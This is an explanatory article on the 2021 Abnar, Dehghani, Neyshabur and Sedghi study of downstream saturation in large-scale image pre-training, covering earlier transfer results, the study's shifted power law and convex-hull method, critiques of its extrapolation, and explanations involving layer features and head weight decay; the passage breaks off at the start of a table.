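# Downstream saturation in large-scale pre-training: the 2021 study by Abnar, Dehghani, Neyshabur and Sedghi

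## What was believed about pre-training and transfer before October 2021

Downstream saturation is a pattern in machine learning in which a model's accuracy on new tasks levels off while its accuracy on its original training task keeps rising. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues reported it in October 2021 in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, which compared more than 4,800 image-recognition models. By then, many researchers had come to expect that a bigger and better original training run would improve everything people later did with the model. There was evidence for this, but most of the experiments were much narrower in scope than the claim.

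### How a model carries over to a new task

Pre-training means training a model on one very large dataset before using it for other tasks. Suppose engineers train a network to identify what is in several hundred million photographs from the web. Identifying photographs is the upstream task, and the network's upstream accuracy is the share of held-out photographs (ones not used in training) that it labels correctly. If a pathology lab then uses the same network to sort microscope images of tumour tissue, that is a downstream task, and the network's accuracy on it is its downstream accuracy.

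The tissue example comes from *Multi-class texture analysis in colorectal cancer histology*, in which Kather, Weis and colleagues (2016) published 5,000 images of human colorectal cancer in eight categories, including tumour epithelium, immune cells, fat and empty background. The images are tiles of 150 by 150 pixels, 625 per category, all from ten slides in one hospital archive, according to *Two Ensemble-CNN Approaches for Colorectal Cancer Tissue Type Classification*. Abnar and colleagues used this collection as one of their downstream tests, in one setting with only 25 labelled examples per class, or 200 images in total. Nobody would expect a large network trained from scratch on 200 images to do well. The hope is that pre-training on photographs has already taught the network most of what it needs.

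An image-classification network is a stack of layers. All but the last turn the pixels of an image into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer, called the head, turns the features into one score per class. A head trained on web photographs has scores for flowers and vehicles but none for tumour epithelium, so engineers adapting the network to tumour images discard the head and keep the other layers.

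In few-shot evaluation, engineers freeze all the remaining weights, run the 200 tissue images through the network, and train only a linear classifier on the resulting features. This classifier only computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, so if it does well, the useful information was already in the features. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) computed such classifiers with a least-squares regression that has an exact solution, so the test could be used where fine-tuning would have taken too much compute. In fine-tuning, the other method, engineers attach a new head and continue training all the network's weights on the tissue images.

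Two upstream datasets, JFT-300M and ImageNet-21k, matter for what follows. JFT-300M is an in-house Google collection, and the version in the 2021 study has 303 million images in about 18,000 classes. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues explain in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) that an algorithm assigned the labels from web signals, links between pages and user feedback, and that roughly 20% of the labels are noisy, such as "tortoise" on pictures of tortoise-shell glasses. Class sizes are also very uneven, with more than two million images of flowers and 131 of train conductors. ImageNet-21k is public and has 14 million images in 21,000 classes. "ImageNet" alone usually means a smaller part of it, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. This smaller ImageNet is the upstream task in some of the older studies below and a downstream task in the newer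 ones.

The 2021 study covers three families of network. A ResNet, the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), is a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) with shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output. A Vision Transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, cuts an image into patches and processes them the way a language model processes words. An MLP-Mixer, described in *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021), alternates simple networks that work inside each patch with others that mix information across patches, and uses neither convolution nor the Transformer's attention layers.

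### How the optimistic view formed

Part of the optimism came from results on JFT-300M. Sun and colleagues pre-trained ResNets on it and found gains on every vision task they tried: classification, object detection, segmentation and human pose estimation. On ImageNet, a network that started from JFT weights reached 79.2% accuracy, against 77.5% for one that started from random weights. Performance grew with the logarithm of the number of pre-training images. Growth of this kind is slow, since each tenfold increase in data gives about the same improvement, but it has no upper limit.

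Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) studied the question more systematically in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*. They tested 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other datasets. These covered subjects including food, birds, cars, aircraft, textures and scenes, and each had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on each network's frozen features, fine-tuned the network, and trained the same architecture from scratch.

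To compare easy datasets with hard ones, they applied a logit transform, which replaces an accuracy p with the logarithm of its odds, log(p/(1−p)). An accuracy of 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and a logit of 0. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the logit is about 2.20, and at 99% they are 99 to 1 and about 4.60. The step from 90% to 99% is therefore slightly longer on this scale than the step from 50% to 90%. The top end is stretched because one percentage point means more there. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them.

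After the logit transform, ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 datasets lay almost on a straight line. The correlation was 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 for fine-tuning. It fell to 0.55 for training from scratch, so a good architecture explains some of the benefit but probably not all of it. If the rising line continued, downstream accuracy would approach 100% as upstream accuracy did, because both logits would grow without limit.

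The 0.99 correlation has three limitations. It describes average accuracy over 12 datasets, which can rise even if accuracy on one or two of them does not. The 16 networks also span only about half a unit of ImageNet accuracy on the logit scale, and the best of them is more than three units short of 99%. Finally, the result depends on training all the networks with the same recipe. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available networks, which different teams had trained with different settings, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training details, such as label smoothing (softening the target labels to make the network less confident). Together these details changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they changed average transfer accuracy about as much as replacing the worst network with the best.

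Pre-training on ImageNet helped little on two of the datasets. With one of the stronger networks, fine-tuning reached 93.3% accuracy on a dataset of car models, against 92.7% for training from scratch, and 89.0% against 88.8% on aircraft. ImageNet has more car pictures than the car dataset, but it sorts them into 10 broad classes, while the car dataset has 196 classes by make, model and year. The paper concluded that ImageNet features are less general than people had suggested. Readers seem to have remembered the correlation better than these results.

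In language, the evidence came in a different currency. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured loss, a penalty that is large when the model gives low probability to the word that actually comes next. They found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power, as long as the other two are not holding the model back. For parameters N the law is

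L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant that depends on how one splits the text into pieces. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The authors had no sign of flattening at the top of their range, though they noted that the curve must flatten somewhere before zero, because nobody can predict natural text perfectly.

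The same paper has a small result about transfer that fits the optimistic view well. The models had trained on a single collection of web pages and were also tested on books, Wikipedia and other web text. Loss on all of these fell along with loss on the training collection, and the gap stayed roughly constant. A model's loss on the other texts depended almost entirely on its loss on the training collection. But every test used the same task, predicting the next piece of text, and mostly similar material.

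Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, went further afield, from ordinary text to Python code. They pre-trained models on text, fine-tuned them on Python, and asked how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They named this quantity the effective data transferred, D_T, and when Python was scarce it followed

D_T = k · (D_F)^0.18 · N^0.38

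with D_F the amount of fine-tuning data, N the number of parameters and k a constant. In one of their examples, a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pre-training was worth about 1,000 times as much Python as the model had received. Because the second exponent is about twice the first, making the model ten times larger was worth about as much as collecting a hundred times more fine-tuning data. With a fixed small supply of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, and pre-trained ones continued to improve.

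This was good news for anyone planning a larger pre-training run, but it came from one pair of datasets. Hernandez and colleagues list as limitations that they measured transfer only to Python, and only in unsupervised training (training without human labels). They also found that their smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained, once there were more than 100 million characters of Python to train on. They called this "ossification", suggesting that pre-training had left the weights in a poor position from which further training could not recover. Few others were studying how transfer scales, and in 2024 *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* still described earlier work as scarce.

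In vision, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had ended their scaling study by remarking that Vision Transformers "appear not to saturate within the range tried". In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) extended that range by training models with five million to two billion parameters on up to three billion images from a larger version of JFT. Their biggest model reached 84.86% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier and 10 labelled examples per class, more than five points above the previous best Vision Transformer. It reached 69.52% with one example per class, and 90.45%, a record at the time, when fine-tuned on all of ImageNet.

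This is probably the most impressive result in favour of scaling that image researchers had before October 2021, but a plain power law did not fit the best models. Zhai and colleagues had to add a constant, so that error E falls with computing power C roughly as E = aC^(−b) + c and never goes below c. They took this as support for the idea that ImageNet has a performance ceiling of its own. However, they plotted downstream error against computing power, which leaves open whether the error floor belongs to ImageNet or to the relation between ImageNet and the upstream task.

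### Early dissent from medical imaging

Some researchers had doubted the general story for years. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) studied two medical tasks: diagnosing diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs and detecting five conditions in chest X-rays. A typical ImageNet photograph has one clear subject, whereas a diagnosis from a retinal photograph can depend on a few small red dots.

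They compared standard ImageNet networks with much smaller ones, each with and without ImageNet pre-training. Their score for the retina task is the chance that the network ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. A ResNet with 23.6 million parameters scored 96.4% from scratch and 96.7% with pre-training, while a network with 1.1 million parameters scored 95.8% either way. The gap between the two networks was less than one point on this task but more than 18 points on ImageNet, where the ResNet scored 92% and the smaller network 73.5% (counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses). On the chest X-rays, pre-training helped with some conditions and slightly hurt with others.

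It is less clear how much this counts against large-scale pre-training. The retina and X-ray datasets each had around 200,000 images, and pre-training should matter least when labelled data is plentiful. When Raghu and colleagues cut the retina set to 5,000 images, pre-training raised the ResNet from 92.2% to 94.6%, while two of the smaller networks gained 0.3 points or less and ended below 94%. So the large pre-trained network came out slightly ahead in the condition closest to the tissue example. The upstream dataset was also only ImageNet, which is a couple of hundred times smaller than JFT-300M, so the pre-training may have been too small. Still, *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) also warned that the link between ImageNet accuracy and downstream accuracy may not hold for medical images.

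### Three claims inside one

Abnar and colleagues describe the mood of 2021 as two views that supported each other: that larger models and datasets bring large improvements, and that these improvements carry over to downstream tasks. If so, they point out, effort spent on one massive dataset would solve many other tasks "almost for free". One can call the whole package the uniform scaling claim. It is easier to test in three parts:

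(a) Upstream performance improves predictably with scale.

(b) Every downstream task improves along with upstream performance.

(c) One pre-trained model can be the best for all tasks.

By October 2021 there was strong evidence, at least in language, that upstream performance improves predictably with scale, but this did not show that downstream performance would improve too. A network could get steadily better at telling 18,000 kinds of photograph apart without its features becoming more useful for tissue slides.

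The claim about every downstream task also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a better upstream model tends to be at least somewhat better on other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues had good evidence that this held on average, for ordinary photographs and a uniform training recipe. The strong form is that downstream accuracy keeps rising for as long as upstream accuracy does, which people mostly inferred by extrapolating beyond the data.

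The idea of a single best model had the least evidence, and none of these papers set out to test it. It can be false even if every task improves with scale, because two models that perform equally well upstream may differ downstream, with one better on pets and the other on tissue. The work of Kornblith and colleagues contained a small hint of this. Inception-ResNet v2 and NASNet Large had the highest ImageNet accuracy, but Inception v4 was the best network on both cars and aircraft.

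## The 2021 study: downstream accuracy levels off as upstream accuracy rises

Testing whether every downstream task improves with upstream accuracy requires many pre-trained networks, some weak and some strong. Training thousands of them for a single paper would have been very expensive, even at Google. Abnar and colleagues instead gathered results from networks that other researchers had already trained for their own projects, then trained a smaller set themselves under controlled conditions.

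### The networks and the tasks

The collection has 2,974 Vision Transformers, 1,593 MLP-Mixers and 249 ResNets, each with between ten million and ten billion parameters. Some were trained on JFT-300M and the others on ImageNet-21k. They also differed in shape, learning rate, optimiser, length of training, weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's weights small) and other choices their makers were testing.

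People had chosen these settings for other purposes, usually to get a high score on ImageNet, so nobody could have steered the result towards downstream saturation. Abnar and colleagues acknowledge, however, that choosing settings this way could bias the results. The mix of architectures is also uneven. Their main plot for JFT has about 1,500 Vision Transformers, 1,400 MLP-Mixers and only 16 ResNets, while the one for ImageNet-21k has about 1,400 Vision Transformers, 90 MLP-Mixers and 233 ResNets. Any comparison between the two upstream datasets is therefore partly a comparison between architectures.

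Many of the 25 downstream tasks use ordinary photographs of pets, birds, cars, flowers or scenery. Others use images less like those found on the web: colorectal tissue images, aerial pictures of land use, retinal photographs, and computer-generated scenes in which the network has to count objects or judge distances. Most of the tests are few-shot, with 1 to 25 labelled examples per class. The authors chose this setting because pre-training helps most when labels are scarce.

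For the controlled runs, they trained Vision Transformers on JFT and varied the number of parameters (9.5, 30, 102 or 324 million), the share of JFT used for training (from 2% to 100%), and the number of epochs, or passes through the data (7, 14 or 21). They kept nearly everything else fixed.

### Why upstream accuracy is on the horizontal axis

Most scaling studies plot performance against computing power, data or model size. Such a plot also depends on how well each network was tuned. If a team tunes its largest model more carefully than its small ones, size will look more useful than it is. Plotting downstream accuracy against upstream accuracy partly avoids this problem, because each network appears at the upstream accuracy it reached, however it got there. It also addresses the practical question of how much an extra point of upstream accuracy helps on another task.

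Predicting downstream accuracy from upstream accuracy only works if model size, data and training time affect downstream accuracy mainly through upstream accuracy. The controlled runs support this, since the points for a given task fell along roughly the same curve whichever of the three the researchers increased. A small network trained on a lot of data and a larger one trained on less should therefore do about equally well downstream if their upstream accuracies match.

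For some tasks the match is looser. Abnar and colleagues fitted a curve to the controlled runs for each task and measured its prediction error on a scale where always guessing the average accuracy would score 1. The error was 0.19 for ImageNet but 0.45 for grading diabetic eye disease, 0.44 for KITTI (judging the distance to a vehicle) and 0.40 for Camelyon (finding cancer in lymph-node tissue). The eye-disease task uses retinal photographs, for which Raghu and colleagues had already found that ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide. In three pairs of tasks, including the two built from the computer-generated CLEVR dataset, both tasks have the same error to six decimal places. This looks like a mistake in the table, so the individual values may not deserve much weight.

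### Fitting the best networks

In the large collection, the points for each task form a wide cloud, because networks with the same upstream accuracy can have very different downstream accuracies. A curve fitted to all the points would describe the average network, and that average depends on the kinds of network people trained most often. The authors wanted to know what the best networks could do, so they fitted their curve to the top edge of the cloud's convex hull, which is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points.

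The hull often includes points where there is no network, but one can build a classifier for any of them by choosing at random which network answers for each image. Suppose one network has 40% upstream accuracy and 70% downstream accuracy, and another has 50% and 72%. If a fair coin decides between them for each image, the combination has an expected accuracy of 45% upstream and 71% downstream. A biased coin gives the other points on the straight line between the two networks, and choosing among more networks with suitable probabilities gives every point in the hull. This works because the expected number of correct answers on each task is the weighted average of the networks' own numbers of correct answers.

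Such a randomised classifier justifies treating the top edge of the hull as achievable performance, even though nobody needs to use one in practice. Fitting curves to the hull also gave better predictions. When Abnar and colleagues held back the networks with the highest upstream accuracy, curves fitted to the hull predicted those networks' downstream accuracy with about a tenth of the error of curves fitted to all the points.

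They also argue that the density of the points does not affect the hull. This seems too strong, because the best of 500 networks will usually beat the best of 20, even if both groups come from the same distribution. Very accurate networks tend to be expensive, so people probably try fewer settings for them. The hull could then be too low at its right-hand end, which would look just like saturation. They did check that their fits were stable on random samples of as few as 500 networks, but random sampling thins out every part of the cloud equally, so it cannot detect this problem. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate a high quantile, a level that only a small share of models exceed at a given amount of computing power. This method should depend less on the few best models.

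### The formula

Write e_US for the upstream error (one minus upstream accuracy) and e_DS for the downstream error. The study's law is

e_DS = k(e_US)^α + e_IR

where k, α and e_IR are constants that one fits separately for each combination of downstream task, upstream dataset and number of shots. Without e_IR this would be an ordinary power law, a straight line when both errors are on logarithmic scales, and downstream error would go to zero along with upstream error. Adding e_IR makes it a shifted power law. It flattens at a downstream error of e_IR, the irreducible error, and the corresponding accuracy, 1 − e_IR, is the saturation value.

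Suppose, with made-up constants, that k = 0.8, α = 2 and e_IR = 0.15. At 50% upstream accuracy, the upstream error is 0.5, so the downstream error is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.15 = 0.35, or 65% accuracy. The same calculation gives 46% downstream accuracy at 30% upstream, 80% at 75%, and 85% at 100%. Raising upstream accuracy from 50% to 75% adds 15 points downstream, and raising it from 75% to 100% adds only five.

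Abnar and colleagues used a logarithmic scale instead of the logit transform, with which Kornblith and colleagues had found a nearly straight line. Abnar and colleagues thought the logit unsuitable because it treats accuracies above and below 50% symmetrically. The choice does not seem to matter much for the main result, since they found that the relationship bends on either scale. They suspect that Kornblith and colleagues found a straight line because the networks in the earlier study covered too narrow a range of accuracy.

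### What levelled off

On colorectal histology and the UC-Merced land-use images, downstream accuracy flattened within the range of upstream accuracy that the networks covered. In the controlled runs, larger networks and longer training still improved upstream accuracy, but after a certain point they hardly improved accuracy on these two tasks. On Cars and Caltech101 (photographs of 101 kinds of object), accuracy was still rising at the end of the range, but more and more slowly.

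The fitted saturation value varied with the downstream task, the upstream dataset and the number of shots, and was often well below 100%. In the abstract on Google's page for the paper, an ICLR 2022 spotlight, Abnar and colleagues call their results "a strong case against" the idea that proper scaling yields one model that succeeds at all downstream tasks in few-shot settings.

The evidence for a single best model is mixed. Abnar and colleagues took the networks on the top edge for ImageNet and compared them with the best available networks on other tasks. They came close on several tasks but not on others, so a team that picks its network by ImageNet score will sometimes pick the wrong one for its own task. The gap became much smaller as upstream accuracy rose. If that trend continued, the choice of network would matter less for stronger models, although the gap may also have shrunk because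 there were fewer strong networks to choose from.

The authors also fine-tuned the controlled networks on VTAB, a benchmark of 19 tasks that includes natural photographs, specialised images such as medical and satellite ones, and structured tasks such as counting objects. The results looked similar to the few-shot ones. Downstream accuracy levelled off, and varying network size, data or epochs in pre-training again moved the networks along about the same curve. VTAB was also a test with few labels, since each task had only 1,000 labelled examples.

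### How much one can read into the end of the curve

Abnar and colleagues fitted the formula to networks with up to 45% upstream accuracy, and it predicted downstream accuracy well for networks between 45% and 50%. The saturation value is the fitted curve's value at 100% upstream accuracy, about 50 points beyond the data.

The table compares the downstream accuracy from the illustrative curve above with that from a curve that has no floor, e_DS = 0.862(e_US)^1.3. The constants in this second curve are also made up.

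| Upstream accuracy | With a floor: 0.8(e_US)² + 0.15 | Without a floor: 0.862(e_US)^1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| 30% | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| 40% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 75% | 80.0% | 85.8% |
| 100% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

The two curves differ by at most about 0.6 points between 30% and 50% upstream accuracy, and by less than half a point between 45% and 50%, the range the authors used for checking. Yet one curve ends at a hard limit of 85% downstream accuracy and the other reaches 100%. A good prediction in the checking range is therefore very little help in deciding which curve is right.

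Weak networks help more, because the two curves differ by almost five points at 10% upstream accuracy. The study included networks this weak, but using them only works if the same formula holds for weak and strong networks, which is doubtful. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, give a simple example in which it does not. As a classifier sees more data, its error first stays near random guessing, then falls quickly, and only later follows a shifted power law. A shifted power law fitted to data that included the early stages extrapolated badly.

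The same paper, which shares an author with the 2021 study, argues more broadly that scaling formulas should be judged by how well they extrapolate. Its authors trained a Vision Transformer on JFT and tracked its 10-shot error on ImageNet as it saw more images. Five shifted power laws, with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40, almost coincided on the data up to 500 million images. The curve with exponent −0.24 fitted those data best, but the one with −0.40 best predicted the error between one and two billion images. A steeper exponent can match the same data only if the error floor is higher, so in this case the best fit would have understated the levelling-off, though extrapolation can also overstate it.

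In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) compared five formulas on 72 few-shot image tasks. The shifted power law extrapolated best on only about 4% of them. Their own formula, which smoothly joins several power laws end to end, did best on 69%. The horizontal axis was the amount of upstream data rather than upstream accuracy, so the comparison is not a direct test of the 2021 law. However, they also refit the 2021 study's ImageNet results with upstream accuracy on the axis, and their formula predicted the held-out points well. Their formula also includes a constant for a floor, so the comparison gives more reason to doubt the exact saturation values than to doubt that saturation occurs.

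Estimates of the error floor can also be unstable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 training runs of small language models. The curves agreed well near the data, but the estimates of irreducible error varied greatly between samples. The researchers conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to saturate. By that standard, the saturation values for Cars and Caltech101 are much less reliable than the flattening on colorectal histology and UC-Merced, which is fairly well supported.

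The extra term does not make a floor inevitable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a paper on language models, allowed the fitted maximum accuracy to fall below 100%, but for seven benchmarks it stayed at 100%. A more useful check is to fit the data with and without the term and see which version better predicts larger models. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) did this for models trained on images with captions, and the version with a floor predicted better. In the 2021 study, five points of held-out upstream accuracy would probably have been too few to show which version was better.

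Some of the bend also comes from the method. The top edge of a convex hull can never get steeper from left to right, so even if the true relationship were a straight line with some scatter, the edge would tend to bow and look a little like saturation. The controlled runs are the best evidence that the saturation is not only an artifact of the hull, because they flatten on colorectal histology and UC-Merced without one. On ImageNet, however, the controlled points lie close to a straight line through the middle of the cloud, so the case for a floor there depends much more on the hull and the formula.

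### What sort of floor it is

If the floor is real, Bayes error is not the whole explanation, according to Abnar and colleagues. Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, for example because some tissue images are so ambiguous that experts disagree about them. It depends only on the downstream task, whereas the fitted e_IR changes with the upstream dataset and the number of labelled examples the classifier gets.

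This is a good argument, although the evidence from the upstream datasets is weaker than it looks because the mix of architectures differs. If more labelled examples lower e_IR, then e_IR is the floor for a classifier with a given number of examples, and the task itself may allow much higher accuracy. For example, if accuracy saturates at 85% with 25 examples per class, the same pre-trained network could still exceed 85% when a hospital has 10,000 labelled slides.

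Abnar et al. write that k and e_IR fall as the number of shots rises, for every combination of upstream and downstream task. But in their table of correlations, which covers 16 combinations, k rises with the number of shots in four and e_IR rises in two. The correlation between e_IR and the number of shots is only 0.02 for UC-Merced with JFT, but it is 0.94 for pets with ImageNet-21k. The increase for pets may still be small, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. However, giving a classifier more pictures of each breed is unlikely to raise the lowest error it could ever reach, so the most likely explanation is that the fitted e_IR is partly an artefact of the extrapolation.

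Finally, 100% upstream accuracy may be impossible, because a network cannot reliably predict JFT's noisy labels. In a footnote, Abnar and colleagues say that the saturation value should strictly be the downstream accuracy at the upstream task's Bayes error, and that they leave this out for simplicity. If upstream accuracy could never exceed 80%, the two curves in the table would end at about 82% and 89%, so even the one without a floor in its formula would level off below 100%.

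## Why it levels off: the network's layers and its output head

Abnar and colleagues looked for the cause of saturation by comparing features from different layers of the networks and by changing how the head learns during pre-training.

### Features from lower layers

Few-shot evaluation normally uses features from the layer just below the head. Abnar and colleagues also trained few-shot classifiers on features from lower layers. For ImageNet, whose photographs resemble those in JFT, accuracy kept improving up to the last layer. For colorectal histology, features from layer 5 or 6, about halfway up the 12-layer Vision Transformer used for most of their own runs, gave better accuracy than the final ones. The last layer was not the best for UC-Merced either. These two tasks had levelled off most clearly, and removing the top of the network would not have reduced accuracy on them.

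Earlier research had found that lower layers capture simple features that many image tasks share, while upper layers capture finer distinctions. Downstream accuracy would level off if later gains in upstream accuracy came mostly from the upper layers. For example, a network that gets better at telling similar dog breeds apart will score higher on ImageNet, but it probably won't get better at classifying tumour tissue.

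Abnar and colleagues write that saturation happens when the network "lacks the fine-grained features" a task needs. This could mean that the features are missing from the whole network, or that a middle layer has them and the upper layers lose them. In the second case, using another layer may be enough, whereas missing features call for different pre-training data. The colorectal result suggests that the upper layers lose at least some of the useful information.

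For each task, Abnar and colleagues also plotted downstream accuracy against layer depth and against upstream accuracy on the same graph. The two curves had almost the same shape. This is suggestive, but each curve has its own horizontal axis, and two curves that rise and then flatten are easy to line up when their axes can be stretched separately. The similarity is also only a correlation, since nobody changed the upper layers to see whether saturation went away. A stronger test would take the best layer from each of several networks of different sizes and check whether downstream accuracy still levels off.

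### Changing how the head learns

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each training step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the training data keep counteracting this. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Engineers usually use the same weight decay and learning rate for the whole network, but they can set different values for the head.

Abnar and colleagues took the idea of giving the head its own weight decay from Zhai and colleagues, who pre-trained Vision Transformers on JFT-300M with 64 combinations of weight decay for the head and for the rest of the network (the "body"). With five labelled ImageNet examples per class, these networks reached at most 57% accuracy when head and body had the same weight decay. They reached 61% with 0.01 in the body and 1 or more in the head, although strong decay in the head made them worse at the upstream task.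 Zhai and colleagues guessed that strong decay in the head leaves wider gaps between classes in the features, but said they had no complete explanation.

Abnar and colleagues repeated the experiment on 25 downstream tasks, keeping the body's weight decay at 0.01. Raising the head's weight decay improved upstream accuracy up to a point and then reduced it, while accuracy on several downstream tasks continued to rise. The best weight decay for the head was usually higher for downstream tasks than for the upstream task, and it varied a lot from one downstream task to another. The effect was stronger with one example per class than with 20, and it persisted when they doubled pre-training from 7 to 14 epochs.

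Lowering the head's learning rate had a similar effect, an observation the authors credit to Geoffrey Hinton. As upstream accuracy fell, accuracy on several downstream tasks stayed the same or improved.

The networks in these experiments differ in only one setting, and the best choice still depends on the task. This is more direct evidence against a single best model than the large collection of networks, in which many settings differ at once. But we can't infer from the existence of a trade-off how much of the saturation it causes.

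The trade-off may also depend on the setup. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, a 2026 paper on language models, raised weight decay throughout the network, not just in the head. In three of four sets of models, the highest setting gave the best results after further training on new tasks and raised upstream accuracy by about one point over the lowest setting. In the fourth set, the best setting for new tasks lowered upstream accuracy by one point.

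### Does information move out of the head?

To explain the head results, Abnar and colleagues measured the weight norm and the margin of each layer. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and they treated it as a rough guide to how much information the layer stores. At the head, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For a lower layer, they divided this difference by its sensitivity to changes in that layer's features, which gives roughly how far the features would have to move before the predicted class changes.

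As Abnar et al. raised the head's weight decay, the head's norm and margin shrank. The norms of the layers below grew, mainly near the top of the network, and so did the margin just below the head. They conclude that strong weight decay pushes information from the head into the layers below it. Few-shot evaluation discards the head, so only the information in those layers carries over to the new task.

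This would also explain why the best head weight decay varies between downstream tasks. For each task, the researchers ranked the networks by upstream accuracy and by downstream accuracy, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The best head weight decay was high where the agreement was strong. If the same networks do well both upstream and downstream, what the head has learned is probably useful for both tasks, so it helps to move that information into the lower layers, which are kept when the head is replaced. If the rankings disagree, the head contains little that is useful downstream.

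The account is plausible, but the norms and margins are weak evidence for it. If the head's weights shrank to a tenth of their size and the features below grew fivefold, every class score would halve, leaving aside the head's constant terms, and every prediction would stay the same. The head's norm and margin would both fall, while the margin below it and the norm of the weights that produce the features would grow fivefold. These changes would match all the measurements, even though no information had moved between the head and the layers below it. The rise in downstream accuracy is better evidence that the features improved.

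### Loss functions that help upstream and hurt downstream

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) had already found a conflict near the top of the network. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, they compared nine training objectives, which differ in how they penalise wrong or overconfident answers. They trained eight ResNets on ImageNet with each objective and tested the frozen features on eight other datasets.

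The standard objective, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy, 77.0%, but the best features for most of the other tasks. Cosine softmax reached 77.9% on ImageNet, but its accuracy on car models was 36.7%, compared with 60.3% for softmax cross-entropy.

Kornblith and colleagues traced the problem to class separation. With the standard objective, the average distance in the features between two images of the same class was about 65% of the average distance between any two images. With cosine softmax, it was 36%. Grouping all sports cars into one tight cluster makes them easier to recognise as sports cars but discards the differences between car models. The networks were very similar in their lower layers and differed consistently only in the last third.

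They could also control the squeezing directly, using a setting of cosine softmax called the temperature. This makes the result more than a correlation:

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (0 to 1) | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% |
| 0.03 | 77.5% | 0.475 | 51.8% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.634 | 38.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% |

This supports the general idea that the top of a network can become too specialised. However, one of the nine objectives was a stronger penalty on the size of the head's weights, which is nearly the same as extra weight decay in the head. It had the opposite effect to the one Zhai and Abnar found. ImageNet accuracy rose to 77.7%, while accuracy fell to 50.3% on cars and from 94.0% to 89.8% on flowers.

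Kornblith and colleagues tuned the penalty for ImageNet accuracy, so they stopped near the upstream optimum instead of going past it. This explains part of the disagreement, but not the drop in downstream accuracy. In a revised version of their paper, they suggest that the 2021 networks may have benefited because their upstream and downstream tasks share classes, and they say that this needs testing. There is some weak evidence for this in their own results, where accuracy on pets rose slightly with the stronger penalty, and 25 of the 37 breeds in that dataset are also ImageNet classes.

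If they are right, strong weight decay in the head makes the layer below sort images by upstream class. This helps when the new task uses similar classes and hurts when it depends on differences within those classes. The explanation would fit the finding that the best weight decay is high where upstream and downstream rankings agree. "Moving information down" might then be misleading, because the same change can also remove information.

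When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned their networks, the choice of objective hardly affected accuracy. The best objective averaged 86.4% across the eight datasets, and the standard one averaged 86.2%. Fine-tuning changes the last layers a lot, so it can apparently undo most of the harm from overspecialisation. That makes it harder to explain why Abnar and colleagues saw saturation even after fine-tuning. The 1,000 labelled examples in each of their fine-tuning tasks may have been too few to repair the upper layers, or overspecialised upper layers may be only part of the cause.

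### Better features below the top

*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) turned the idea of overspecialised layers into a general hypothesis. It proposes that in a sufficiently large network, the lower layers build useful features and the upper layers form a "tunnel" that compresses those features, making them worse for unfamiliar data. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this on 64 networks in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, training 8,604 linear classifiers on features from different layers. On new datasets, the features just below the head kept less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy in 39 networks and at least 95% in four.

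But none of these networks had trained on more than 100 classes. Harun and colleagues found that more classes, sharper images, and random cropping and flipping all weakened the tunnel. They also tested widely used networks trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and of these only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. JFT has 18,000 classes, so we would expect little compression in networks trained on it, at least for ordinary photographs like those Harun and colleagues used. This fits the ImageNet result of Abnar and colleagues, but we can infer less from it about tissue slides.

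The closest thing to the stronger test comes from Meta. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, trained networks to match images with their captions, then tested frozen features from different layers. Their largest network has 1.9 billion parameters and 50 layers:

| Task | Best layer | Result there | Result at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
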